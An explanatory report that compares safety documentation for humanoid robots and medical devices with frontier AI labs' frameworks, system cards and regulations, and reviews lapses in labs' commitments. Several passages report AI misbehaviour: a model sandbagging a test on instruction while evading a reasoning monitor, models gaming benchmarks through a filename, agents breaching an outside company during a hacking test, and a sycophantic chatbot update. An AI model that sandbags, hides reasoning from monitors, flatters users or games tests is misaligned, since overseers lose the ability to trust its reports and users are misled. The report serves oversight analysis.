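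Demonstrations usually leave out the conditions as well. In *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, a Chinese article based on a *Forbes* profile, 周 (2026) reports that a video Figure released in June 2026 showed four robots in a BMW factory. According to BMW, only one was doing the work, and Figure had sent five to ten employees to help with the filming. BMW also confirmed that Figure's robots had moved about 90,000 parts, which is a real achievement but doesn't show how they behave when a stranger walks past. Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoid robots are about a decade behind driverless cars in having systems to learn from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so Cass has an interest in that view, but companies like Waymo did need years of driving to build such systems.

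China has written some of these numbers into national standards. The *Beijing Daily* (北京日报) interview *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes the country's first six standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. A robot should succeed in at least 90 per cent of its attempts to grasp rigid objects with one arm, and at least 85 per cent for soft or fragile ones. It must update its information about its joints and posture at least 200 times a second. The advised top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second, about half a strolling pace.

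E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, calls the targets a minimum. They will let buyers compare products, which is useful because every company measures "parts sorted per hour" differently. But most of the targets describe whether the robot can do its work, and a robot that meets the grasping target can still drop 15 glasses in 100. The figure for speed near people is the closest to a safety limit. It is only advice, but a tester can check it without knowing the robot's task.

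### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure is also in a dispute over whether a robot maker should write requirements at all. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in Northern California. Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. Figure denies this, and a spokesperson told CNBC that he was "terminated for poor performance" and that the company would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

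Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint's allegation that chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg "expressed a dislike of written product requirements". Gruendel says he replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety. He also alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing the robots' risks. If that is true, Figure had not done the risk assessment with which ISO 10218 begins.

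According to the complaint, Gruendel prepared a safety plan and presented it to potential investors in 2025. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired* reports his claim that the plan helped secure their money and that Figure "gutted" it the month the funding round closed. Futurism reports that the plan had allegedly been called "unchangeable". Gruendel says he warned company leaders that weakening the plan could look like fraud.

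He says that in July 2025 he measured a robot striking at twenty times the threshold of pain, and he calculated that the force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull. He alleges that another robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the steel door. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists further allegations, including that Figure removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance and stopped work on safety certification.

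These are one side's claims in an employment case, and as of early December 2026 no court had tested them at trial. Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise in July, two months before his dismissal. Such a raise would make poor performance less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

The court could rule for either side without deciding how hard a Figure robot hits or whether the company's safety plan was adequate. The suit relies on three grounds under California law. One protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, even if they are mistaken. Another presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer shows otherwise.

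### The case for building first

OODAloop reports that Adcock has said Figure cares about "turbo velocity". There is a serious argument for speed, because nobody can do a good job of listing the hazards of a general-purpose robot until it has worked somewhere. Engineers who have never watched one mistake a glass door for an open doorway will write many requirements for problems that never occur and overlook real ones.

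In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics says it learned a great deal about industrial safety from early deployments, such as one at Amazon in 2023. The third generation of its robot Digit still had only a remote emergency stop, and the safety controller came later. A committee that wrote a standard before such robots existed might have copied the rule for robot arms, which is to cut the power, and so required a stop that makes the robot fall.

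Rules that come too early can also favour the first design over a better one. E Lei notes that industries usually start mass production first and add standards gradually, and says that the Chinese drafters tried to leave companies free to choose their technology. Delay is also bad for workers, because robots could take over dirty and dangerous jobs that injure people now.

This argument is stronger for tasks than for the robot's body. A company may need months of trials to learn what goes wrong when a robot loads a dishwasher, but it can look up how much force a human chest can bear, because ISO published those limits in 2016. Building first also helps only if someone records what happens. If Figure had no system for tracking near misses, as Gruendel alleges, few people at the company would have learned from a robot punching a refrigerator unless they saw it happen.

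Agility could also learn at low risk because it started in industrial sites, among trained workers and under its customers' safety rules, none of which a home kitchen has. Rodney Brooks, who co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told *Forbes* that he would not leave a humanoid robot near his grandchildren, according to 周. Figure hopes to have a robot doing hours of chores in unfamiliar homes by about May 2027. Adcock says the company would sell to consumers only after it has proved safety and reliability, so even a company in a hurry accepts that a home trial and a sale need different evidence. The maker can add to its written requirements during the trials, but it needs them before it removes the barrier between the robot and people.

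### What Europe will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, and it covers machines for homes as well as factories. Before selling a robot in the EU, the manufacturer will have to assess its risks, list the essential safety requirements that apply to it and document how it meets them. If the machine learns, the assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.

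Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they need an outside body when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. This rule could cover a learned detector that triggers the robot's protective stop, but it would not cover a model that only folds shirts if a separate controller enforces the physical limits. Makers therefore have a reason to keep safety functions simple and separate. They can also dispute whether a model that stops learning before the sale is "self-evolving".

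The regulation also requires autonomous machines of this kind to be able to log each new version of their safety software, and the log must remain available for five years. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Article 43(4) of the AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider determined in advance.

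The AI Act would originally have applied its high-risk requirements directly to AI safety components in machinery, in addition to the machinery rules. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that delay those requirements to August 2028 for AI in regulated products and no longer apply them directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation. Robot makers will therefore work mainly under the Machinery Regulation, part of which is still to be written.

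Standards will fill in some of the detail. If the EU formally recognises a European version of ISO 25785-1, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to adopt it that began in March 2026. Until that project is finished, each maker of a walking robot has to justify its own way of dealing with falls.

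One clause is especially awkward for general-purpose robots because it prohibits the control system of a self-evolving, autonomous machine from making it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The movement space is easy to define with a fence or a map of the rooms. The task is harder to define, because "household chores" covers almost anything, including using knives and kettles. An assessor could test "folding laundry and loading the dishwasher, with no child in the room", but that describes a much more limited product than these companies have promised their investors.

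## What do frontier AI developers write down before a release?

Frontier AI developers cannot list their models' tasks or users in advance, because the models answer questions, write software and operate computers for anyone with an account. Instead, developers write three kinds of document. A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A behaviour specification describes how the model should act. A system card, published with the model, reports the test results and the safeguards.

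| Document | What the company fixes before testing | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Dangerous abilities to look for, and the response to each | Which tests decide, and what score counts |
| Behaviour specification | Rules and values for the model, and which take priority | How often the model may break them |
| System card or risk report | Nothing, because it comes after the tests | How much detail outsiders get |

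### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 11 other companies have since adopted one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists capability thresholds first among the elements the frameworks share. These are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards once a model reaches them.

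A threshold describes something the model may well be able to do, and reaching it only triggers further requirements. The infusion pump, by contrast, must never exceed its dose limit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design new ones. A third covers AI with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, most likely inside AI companies. The last covers AI that could automate research or greatly speed it up. For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't, because it thinks that if careful companies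 paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's assessors think it better to admit such constraints than to leave in place promises that a company will not keep.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two levels: High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards at release for both levels, and also during development for Critical models. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

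Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the addition but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

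### From a stated danger to a system card

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the steps from danger to evidence because the company published something about each one. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

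| Link | Infusion pump | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Overdose | Self-spreading attack on common software, disrupted industrial controls, or a multibillion-dollar break-in at financial systems |
| Requirement or threshold | Motor stops before 10 mg in any 60 minutes | Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Test | Set 12 mg an hour | Benchmarks, plus attempts to break into real products |
| Result | Stopped at 9.99 mg | Working attacks; OpenAI judged the threshold met |
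| Safeguard | Separate chip cuts the power | Trained refusals, monitors, restricted access, isolated training |
| Record | Result for version 2.3 | System card of 3 September 2026 |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would therefore slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

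The ExploitBench benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets in turning each into an attack. Astra scored 100 per cent, but the result is hard to interpret because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of these flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

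Tests on real products matched the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken into a browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

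### Where Astra's chain is weaker than the pump's

A numerical limit such as 10 is clear, but the words "many" and "hardened" in OpenAI's framework are open to interpretation. A browser and an operating system are not many systems. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI nevertheless chose the cautious reading and put Astra in the Critical category, but a company in a greater hurry could have read the same evidence the other way without violating the wording of its framework.

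Negative results are also weaker evidence than positive ones. If Astra breaks into a browser, it has that ability, but if it fails, a better prompt, more time or further training might have made it succeed. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. This problem affects every decision that a model is below a threshold, which is the decision companies usually reach.

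A model might fail a test on purpose, which engineers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was watching, Astra did not hide what it was doing. The experiment measures what Astra can do on request and is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

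Many tests are also proxies, because nobody can safely test the real danger. For the High level in biology, OpenAI runs four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. One of its indicative thresholds is 31 per cent on a set of virology questions, roughly the score of an expert who outscores 80 per cent of other experts. Astra scored about 56 per cent. Such a test measures knowledge on paper, and its link to making a weapon rests on the hypothesis that a lack of practical laboratory skill is the main obstacle for novices.

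The way a developer scores refusals can decide whether a model passes a test. On another of the four tests, experts set the mark at 80 per cent and Astra scored 63, but it had refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90. Under this rule Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

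The tests for the Critical level in biology measure the danger less directly. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says it was difficult to choose. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI also retired an older test, partly because some early versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a name in the test's files that contained "single_true".

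The last weak link is the safeguards, which don't block every harmful request. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cybersecurity requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covers the model alone, and monitors and account checks should stop some of the rest. On the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders decided that the combined safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no numerical threshold for that phrase. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI made little commitment about the level of assurance it needs.

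### Why companies stopped naming the tests in advance

Under the FDA's change control plans, a company sets the passing score before it trains the new version. Anthropic's framework once partly did this by specifying evaluations in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the specified evaluations with a general requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests may miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

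Choosing tests far in advance is difficult, as OpenAI's retired benchmarks show. But a company that chooses its tests late can choose them after seeing how the model performs. Driverless taxi operators face the same problem, and Waymo handles it by setting its targets before each evaluation begins. A model developer could do the same by leaving the tests out of its framework, writing down the tests and passing marks for each model before running them, and publishing both with the results.

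Some thresholds are hard to state. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means that two years of ordinary progress happen in one, so if training ordinarily becomes nine times more effective each year, it would become 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. Researchers could become twice as productive without progress doubling, because computing power and other factors also limit progress.

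Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The July revision addressed the case where progress stays constant but would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. That decision is defensible because the threshold is meant to catch AI research that accelerates itself, but it also means that a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below the threshold. In February, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

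### One principle for teenagers, from specification to score

The best-known behaviour specification is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under it, some of OpenAI's own rules override instructions from companies that build products on the model, and those companies' instructions generally override the user's. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, relies more on explanation. It gives the model values and the reasons for them, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. A tester can turn such a prohibition into pass-or-fail cases fairly easily, but testing "be helpful without flattering people" requires judgement about every answer.

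OpenAI's documents let a reader trace how the company handles teenagers' emotional relationships with chatbots, from principles to test results. The Model Spec sets out the principles, and OpenAI turns them into narrower rules in its safety policies. One rule is that the model should not present itself to someone under 18 as a substitute for real-world relationships. OpenAI built these rules into Astra's training, then ran six sets of tests on difficult conversations, including one on emotional reliance. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six.

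The stricter rules apply only when OpenAI knows or predicts that the user is under 18, so a minor it mistakes for an adult is not covered by them. OpenAI compared the model's test scores with the previous model's but published no passing mark. It also warns that scores on hard cases do not show how often conversations go wrong in ordinary use.

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified the principles on relationships with teenagers on 18 August 2026, sixteen days before it released Astra. Its account of the teenage tests does not identify which version of the Model Spec they check, a detail an auditor would immediately ask for in a medical device file.

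### Studies that compare models with their specifications

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes early results on how well the company's models follow the Model Spec. Outside researchers have since tested 16 models from six developers. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took more than 100 statements from the developers' published specifications, generated prompts to test each one, and used the developers' own models as judges. A company's model should at least satisfy another model from the same company, but the researchers still found systematic inconsistencies, with gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent between developers. A judge that shares the tested model's blind spots would miss some failures, so the true gaps may be larger.

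A model can also fail because the specification gives it no consistent instruction. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock and gives no reason. A rule to assume good intentions favours answering, while a rule against helping with crime favours caution. The researchers gave the requests to twelve leading models, and the models' answers differed substantially in over 70,000 cases.

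Researchers compared five OpenAI models that share a published specification. Frequent violations of the specification by all five were 5 to 13 times as common in the cases where the models disagreed most as in other cases. Disagreement is therefore an easily checked warning sign that a passage is contradictory or incomplete. Three AI judges agreed only moderately about which answers broke the rules, which also suggests that the specification's requirements are unclear. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but anyone can repeat the method on Anthropic's constitution.

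These studies apply the old distinction between verification and validation. When a model breaks a clear rule, verification has failed and the developer should change the model. Conflicting rules are a validation failure, and the developer should change the document, because retraining the model instead will leave its answers to the lock question inconsistent.

### When a new evaluation starts

Anthropic's first policy based the timing of its evaluations on computing power and elapsed time. The 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months' worth of improvements made since the main training ended. Effective compute includes gains from better methods as well as more hardware, so doubling both computing power and efficiency is a fourfold increase.

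Under the current version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic decides what counts as significant in both cases.

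Safety requirements that apply only at release come too late for an AI model because, unlike a medical pump on a laboratory bench, it can harm outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve its isolation and monitoring. Its rules for Astra now include an alignment test, which checks whether the model stays within its instructions. The result can block the model's use inside the company.

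### Was the tested model the released one?

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Outside testers need time before the release, so they often receive a checkpoint that is not quite the final product. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra, including a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The UK's AI Security Institute had too little time to finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra when it works as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about that.

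A difference between the tested and released versions does not always weaken the evidence. A helpful-only checkpoint is right for measuring dangerous ability, because refusals would hide it. Tests of safeguards, however, are evidence only about the refusals and monitors active at the time. Later training could weaken those safeguards, so OpenAI checks old jailbreaks again on each new model. Readers would still benefit from a line beside each result giving the checkpoint, the date and the active safeguards, much as the pump's file gives "version 2.3".

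System cards also change after release. By 29 September, OpenAI had corrected some of Astra's medical scores because of a misconfigured test, revised its description of the alignment results and replaced some of the alignment tests. OpenAI lists these changes with their dates, which is good practice, but anyone who relied on the card in the first week had different figures.

### What counts as a new model

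On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and described them in an appendix to Astra's card. It tested both, classified them at the High level and gave them the previous generation's safeguards. A week later it added another appendix for "dots", agents that use Astra and run continuously. Dots change how people use an existing model, which the FDA would probably care about, since selling the same diagnostic software to patients instead of doctors requires a new application.

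There is no settled rule for when an updated model counts as a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count everything the same company develops from one large initial training run as a single model. Under that rule, a year of further training would not produce a new model, however much its abilities changed, so any reassessment would depend on the duty to update the existing assessment. California's law refers to a new model or a "substantially modified" version, which developers have to interpret for themselves.

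### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

GovAI's assessors observe that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for regulation in all three places. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Companies can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as one way to show that they comply.

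| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Written policy | Framework for the EU's AI Office | Public framework, reviewed every year | Public framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
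| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A company that follows the Code assesses a model fully before release and sends the AI Office a model report with its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. It must update the report when something seriously undermines those reasons. It must also send an update for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

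The Code requires less of a company when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must create no materially different danger, score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, and have no other known difference that would raise the risk. The company then doesn't need independent outside evaluators or six-monthly updates. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself or predate the Code. This condition guards against small losses in safety, which can add up when a company compares each version only with the one before, as with updates to medical devices.

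A less capable model is not necessarily safer. GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Astra at hacking, but it refused only 79.8 per cent of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 91.5 per cent for Astra. Whether it is "similarly safe" depends on whether its lower ability outweighs its weaker refusals, which a company cannot determine from ability benchmarks alone.

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. New York's governor signed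 the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it close to California's law. The agreed version dropped a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

Neither state tells companies which thresholds to choose or approves their frameworks. The laws mainly require companies to keep their own written promises, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. The FDA avoids this problem by rejecting change plans that are too vague to test. Publishing the frameworks helps somewhat, because critics can compare them and embarrass companies whose wording is weak. Some companies also separate their legal commitments from their broader ones. Anthropic, for example, uses separate compliance documents to address terms defined in SB 53 and keeps its scaling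 policy for the risks it considers most important.

### Do reports every six months take engineers away from safety work?

Some in the industry object that regular reports take time from people who would otherwise be making models safer. If a report needs ten specialists for six weeks, twice a year, that is 120 person-weeks, or fewer than three full-time jobs. A large company can easily afford this, but each specialist would lose about a quarter of their working year, and the company cannot quickly hire others who know its tests and models as well.

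Anthropic's experience supports part of the objection. When its policy required evaluations every three months, Anthropic found that teams prioritized frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The objection is weaker for a six-month interval, since Anthropic has now chosen to publish its risk reports at least that often. The Code's exceptions also remove the need for the least useful updates.

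The work this documentation takes depends on how the company collects its evidence. QUMAS, an Irish software company, shortened its outside audits by having its tools record trace links during daily work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already sets out its argument about sabotage as eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. If each claim linked to the tests that support it, the next report could start from the claims whose evidence had changed.

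Less frequent reports also go out of date. Since July 2026, Anthropic's reports may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next one can follow six months later. By then the information in the latest full report could be seven months old. At OpenAI, 26 days separated Astra's system card from the appendix on dots, with two new models in between. The analyses that companies publish between reports therefore matter more than the six-monthly deadline, and they depend on the developer's own view of which changes are significant.

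## Have frontier developers kept their written commitments as releases sped up?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each missed, broken or rewritten at least one written commitment since 2023. Some developers have also held models back to their own disadvantage. Outsiders know about many of the lapses only because a company admitted them, so the companies that examine themselves most closely can look the worst.

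### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with people to please them, when the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

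The cause lay in OpenAI's training process, which scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older signals give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Training then favours the flattering answer if the ratings count for more than a third of the total score. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it concluded that together they may have made the model more flattering.

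Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. The results looked good, but some experienced staff who talked to the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on it. The company relied on the test results over the staff's vague warning, and later called this the wrong decision.

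A medical device file would have listed the rule against flattery with no test result to show that the model followed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce its behavioural changes in advance. Boeing's MCAS change on the 737 MAX also took little programming.

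OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training, more guardrails and more ways for users to test a model before release. The programmer Simon Willison had found it thin, but Willison (2025) compared the longer account to a good engineering report after a system failure. In that account, OpenAI changed its release rules in four ways:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, invented facts or a bad personality, can block a release even when the A/B results are good.
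- Somebody must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who agree to test them.
- OpenAI announces updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones.

These changes address the failure because they let a tester's unease count even when average results are favourable. But the people who want to release the model still make the decision. OpenAI has since published tests of emotional reliance for teenagers but no passing mark, so outsiders cannot tell what result would stop a launch.

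### Late tests and filters that did not run

In 2024, after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed its shortcomings in a passage preserved by the policy site ConductAtlas. It had finished its latest set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required, which was that a model would stay safe even after a sixfold increase in effective compute.

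Anthropic judged that the 2024 lapses had not put safety at real risk, and said it had used the extra three days to improve the tests. That is a fair defence of the delay. The weak testing techniques matter more, because they make a model look less capable than it is, which can lead to the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic then relaxed its rules on the timing and choice of tests, so the lapses could not recur in the same form.

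A longer lapse came to light in August 2026. Anthropic uses classifiers, small models that check each conversation, to block help with biological weapons. It introduced them in May 2025 along with stricter safeguards for its strongest model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, which left about 400,000 chats a day unfiltered for eleven months. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, and Anthropic's policy had allowed weaker filters for trusted users if other controls gave equal protection. But when a company wrongly believes a safeguard is running, every risk assessment that relies on that safeguard is undermined.

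Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report it published on 14 August. It made other admissions in the same report, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let unmonitored agents work without restrictions near sensitive resources. It had also often let the training process grade the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good and hide the rest. Not all of these broke a written rule, but a medical device maker would have to record findings of this kind as non-conformances.

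### Reports that came after the model

In July 2023, several developers, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. They set no deadline, and in 2025 some reports appeared weeks after the models they described.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | Appeared when OpenAI extended access to more subscribers |
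| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | Release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report | Not a frontier model |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | None at release, though an adviser said xAI had run dangerous-capability tests |

Google gave its explanation to the news site TechCrunch, which also obtained OpenAI's explanation about GPT-4.1. Both explanations depend on a label that the company chooses. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but the public could use it from the first day, and for 22 days nobody outside the company could read what it had found about the model's dangers. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 is stronger, since the company already had more capable models on the market. But a less capable model can also be less safe, as GPT-6 Sol's weaker refusals later showed.

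xAI also missed a deadline it had set for itself. On 10 February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The revised framework came out on 20 August, more than three months late and on the same day as the Grok 4 report.

California's law now requires the largest developers to publish a safety report no later than the model's release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A late report, once only an embarrassment, is now a violation, though the law does not settle how complete the report must be.

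### Commitments that changed before they applied

A company can also revise a commitment to avoid breaking it. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay a release whenever its models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. It also promised to define the requirements for its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before training models that needed the third, ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises with this release. By then, a later version of the policy had defined the dangerous capabilities that would trigger ASL-4 but left the safeguards for a future update.

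Eight days before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required the company to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders or staff under a foreign state's control. A narrower standard may be reasonable, because few companies could stop a skilled spy on their own staff. The timing is harder to defend, because changing a standard a week before it applies gives critics little time to object.

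The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic had previously promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 moved several of the strictest measures from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, and some of the later revisions added checks. In April, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

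OpenAI made similar changes in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It stopped treating persuasion as a category to test for, leaving it to other policies. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

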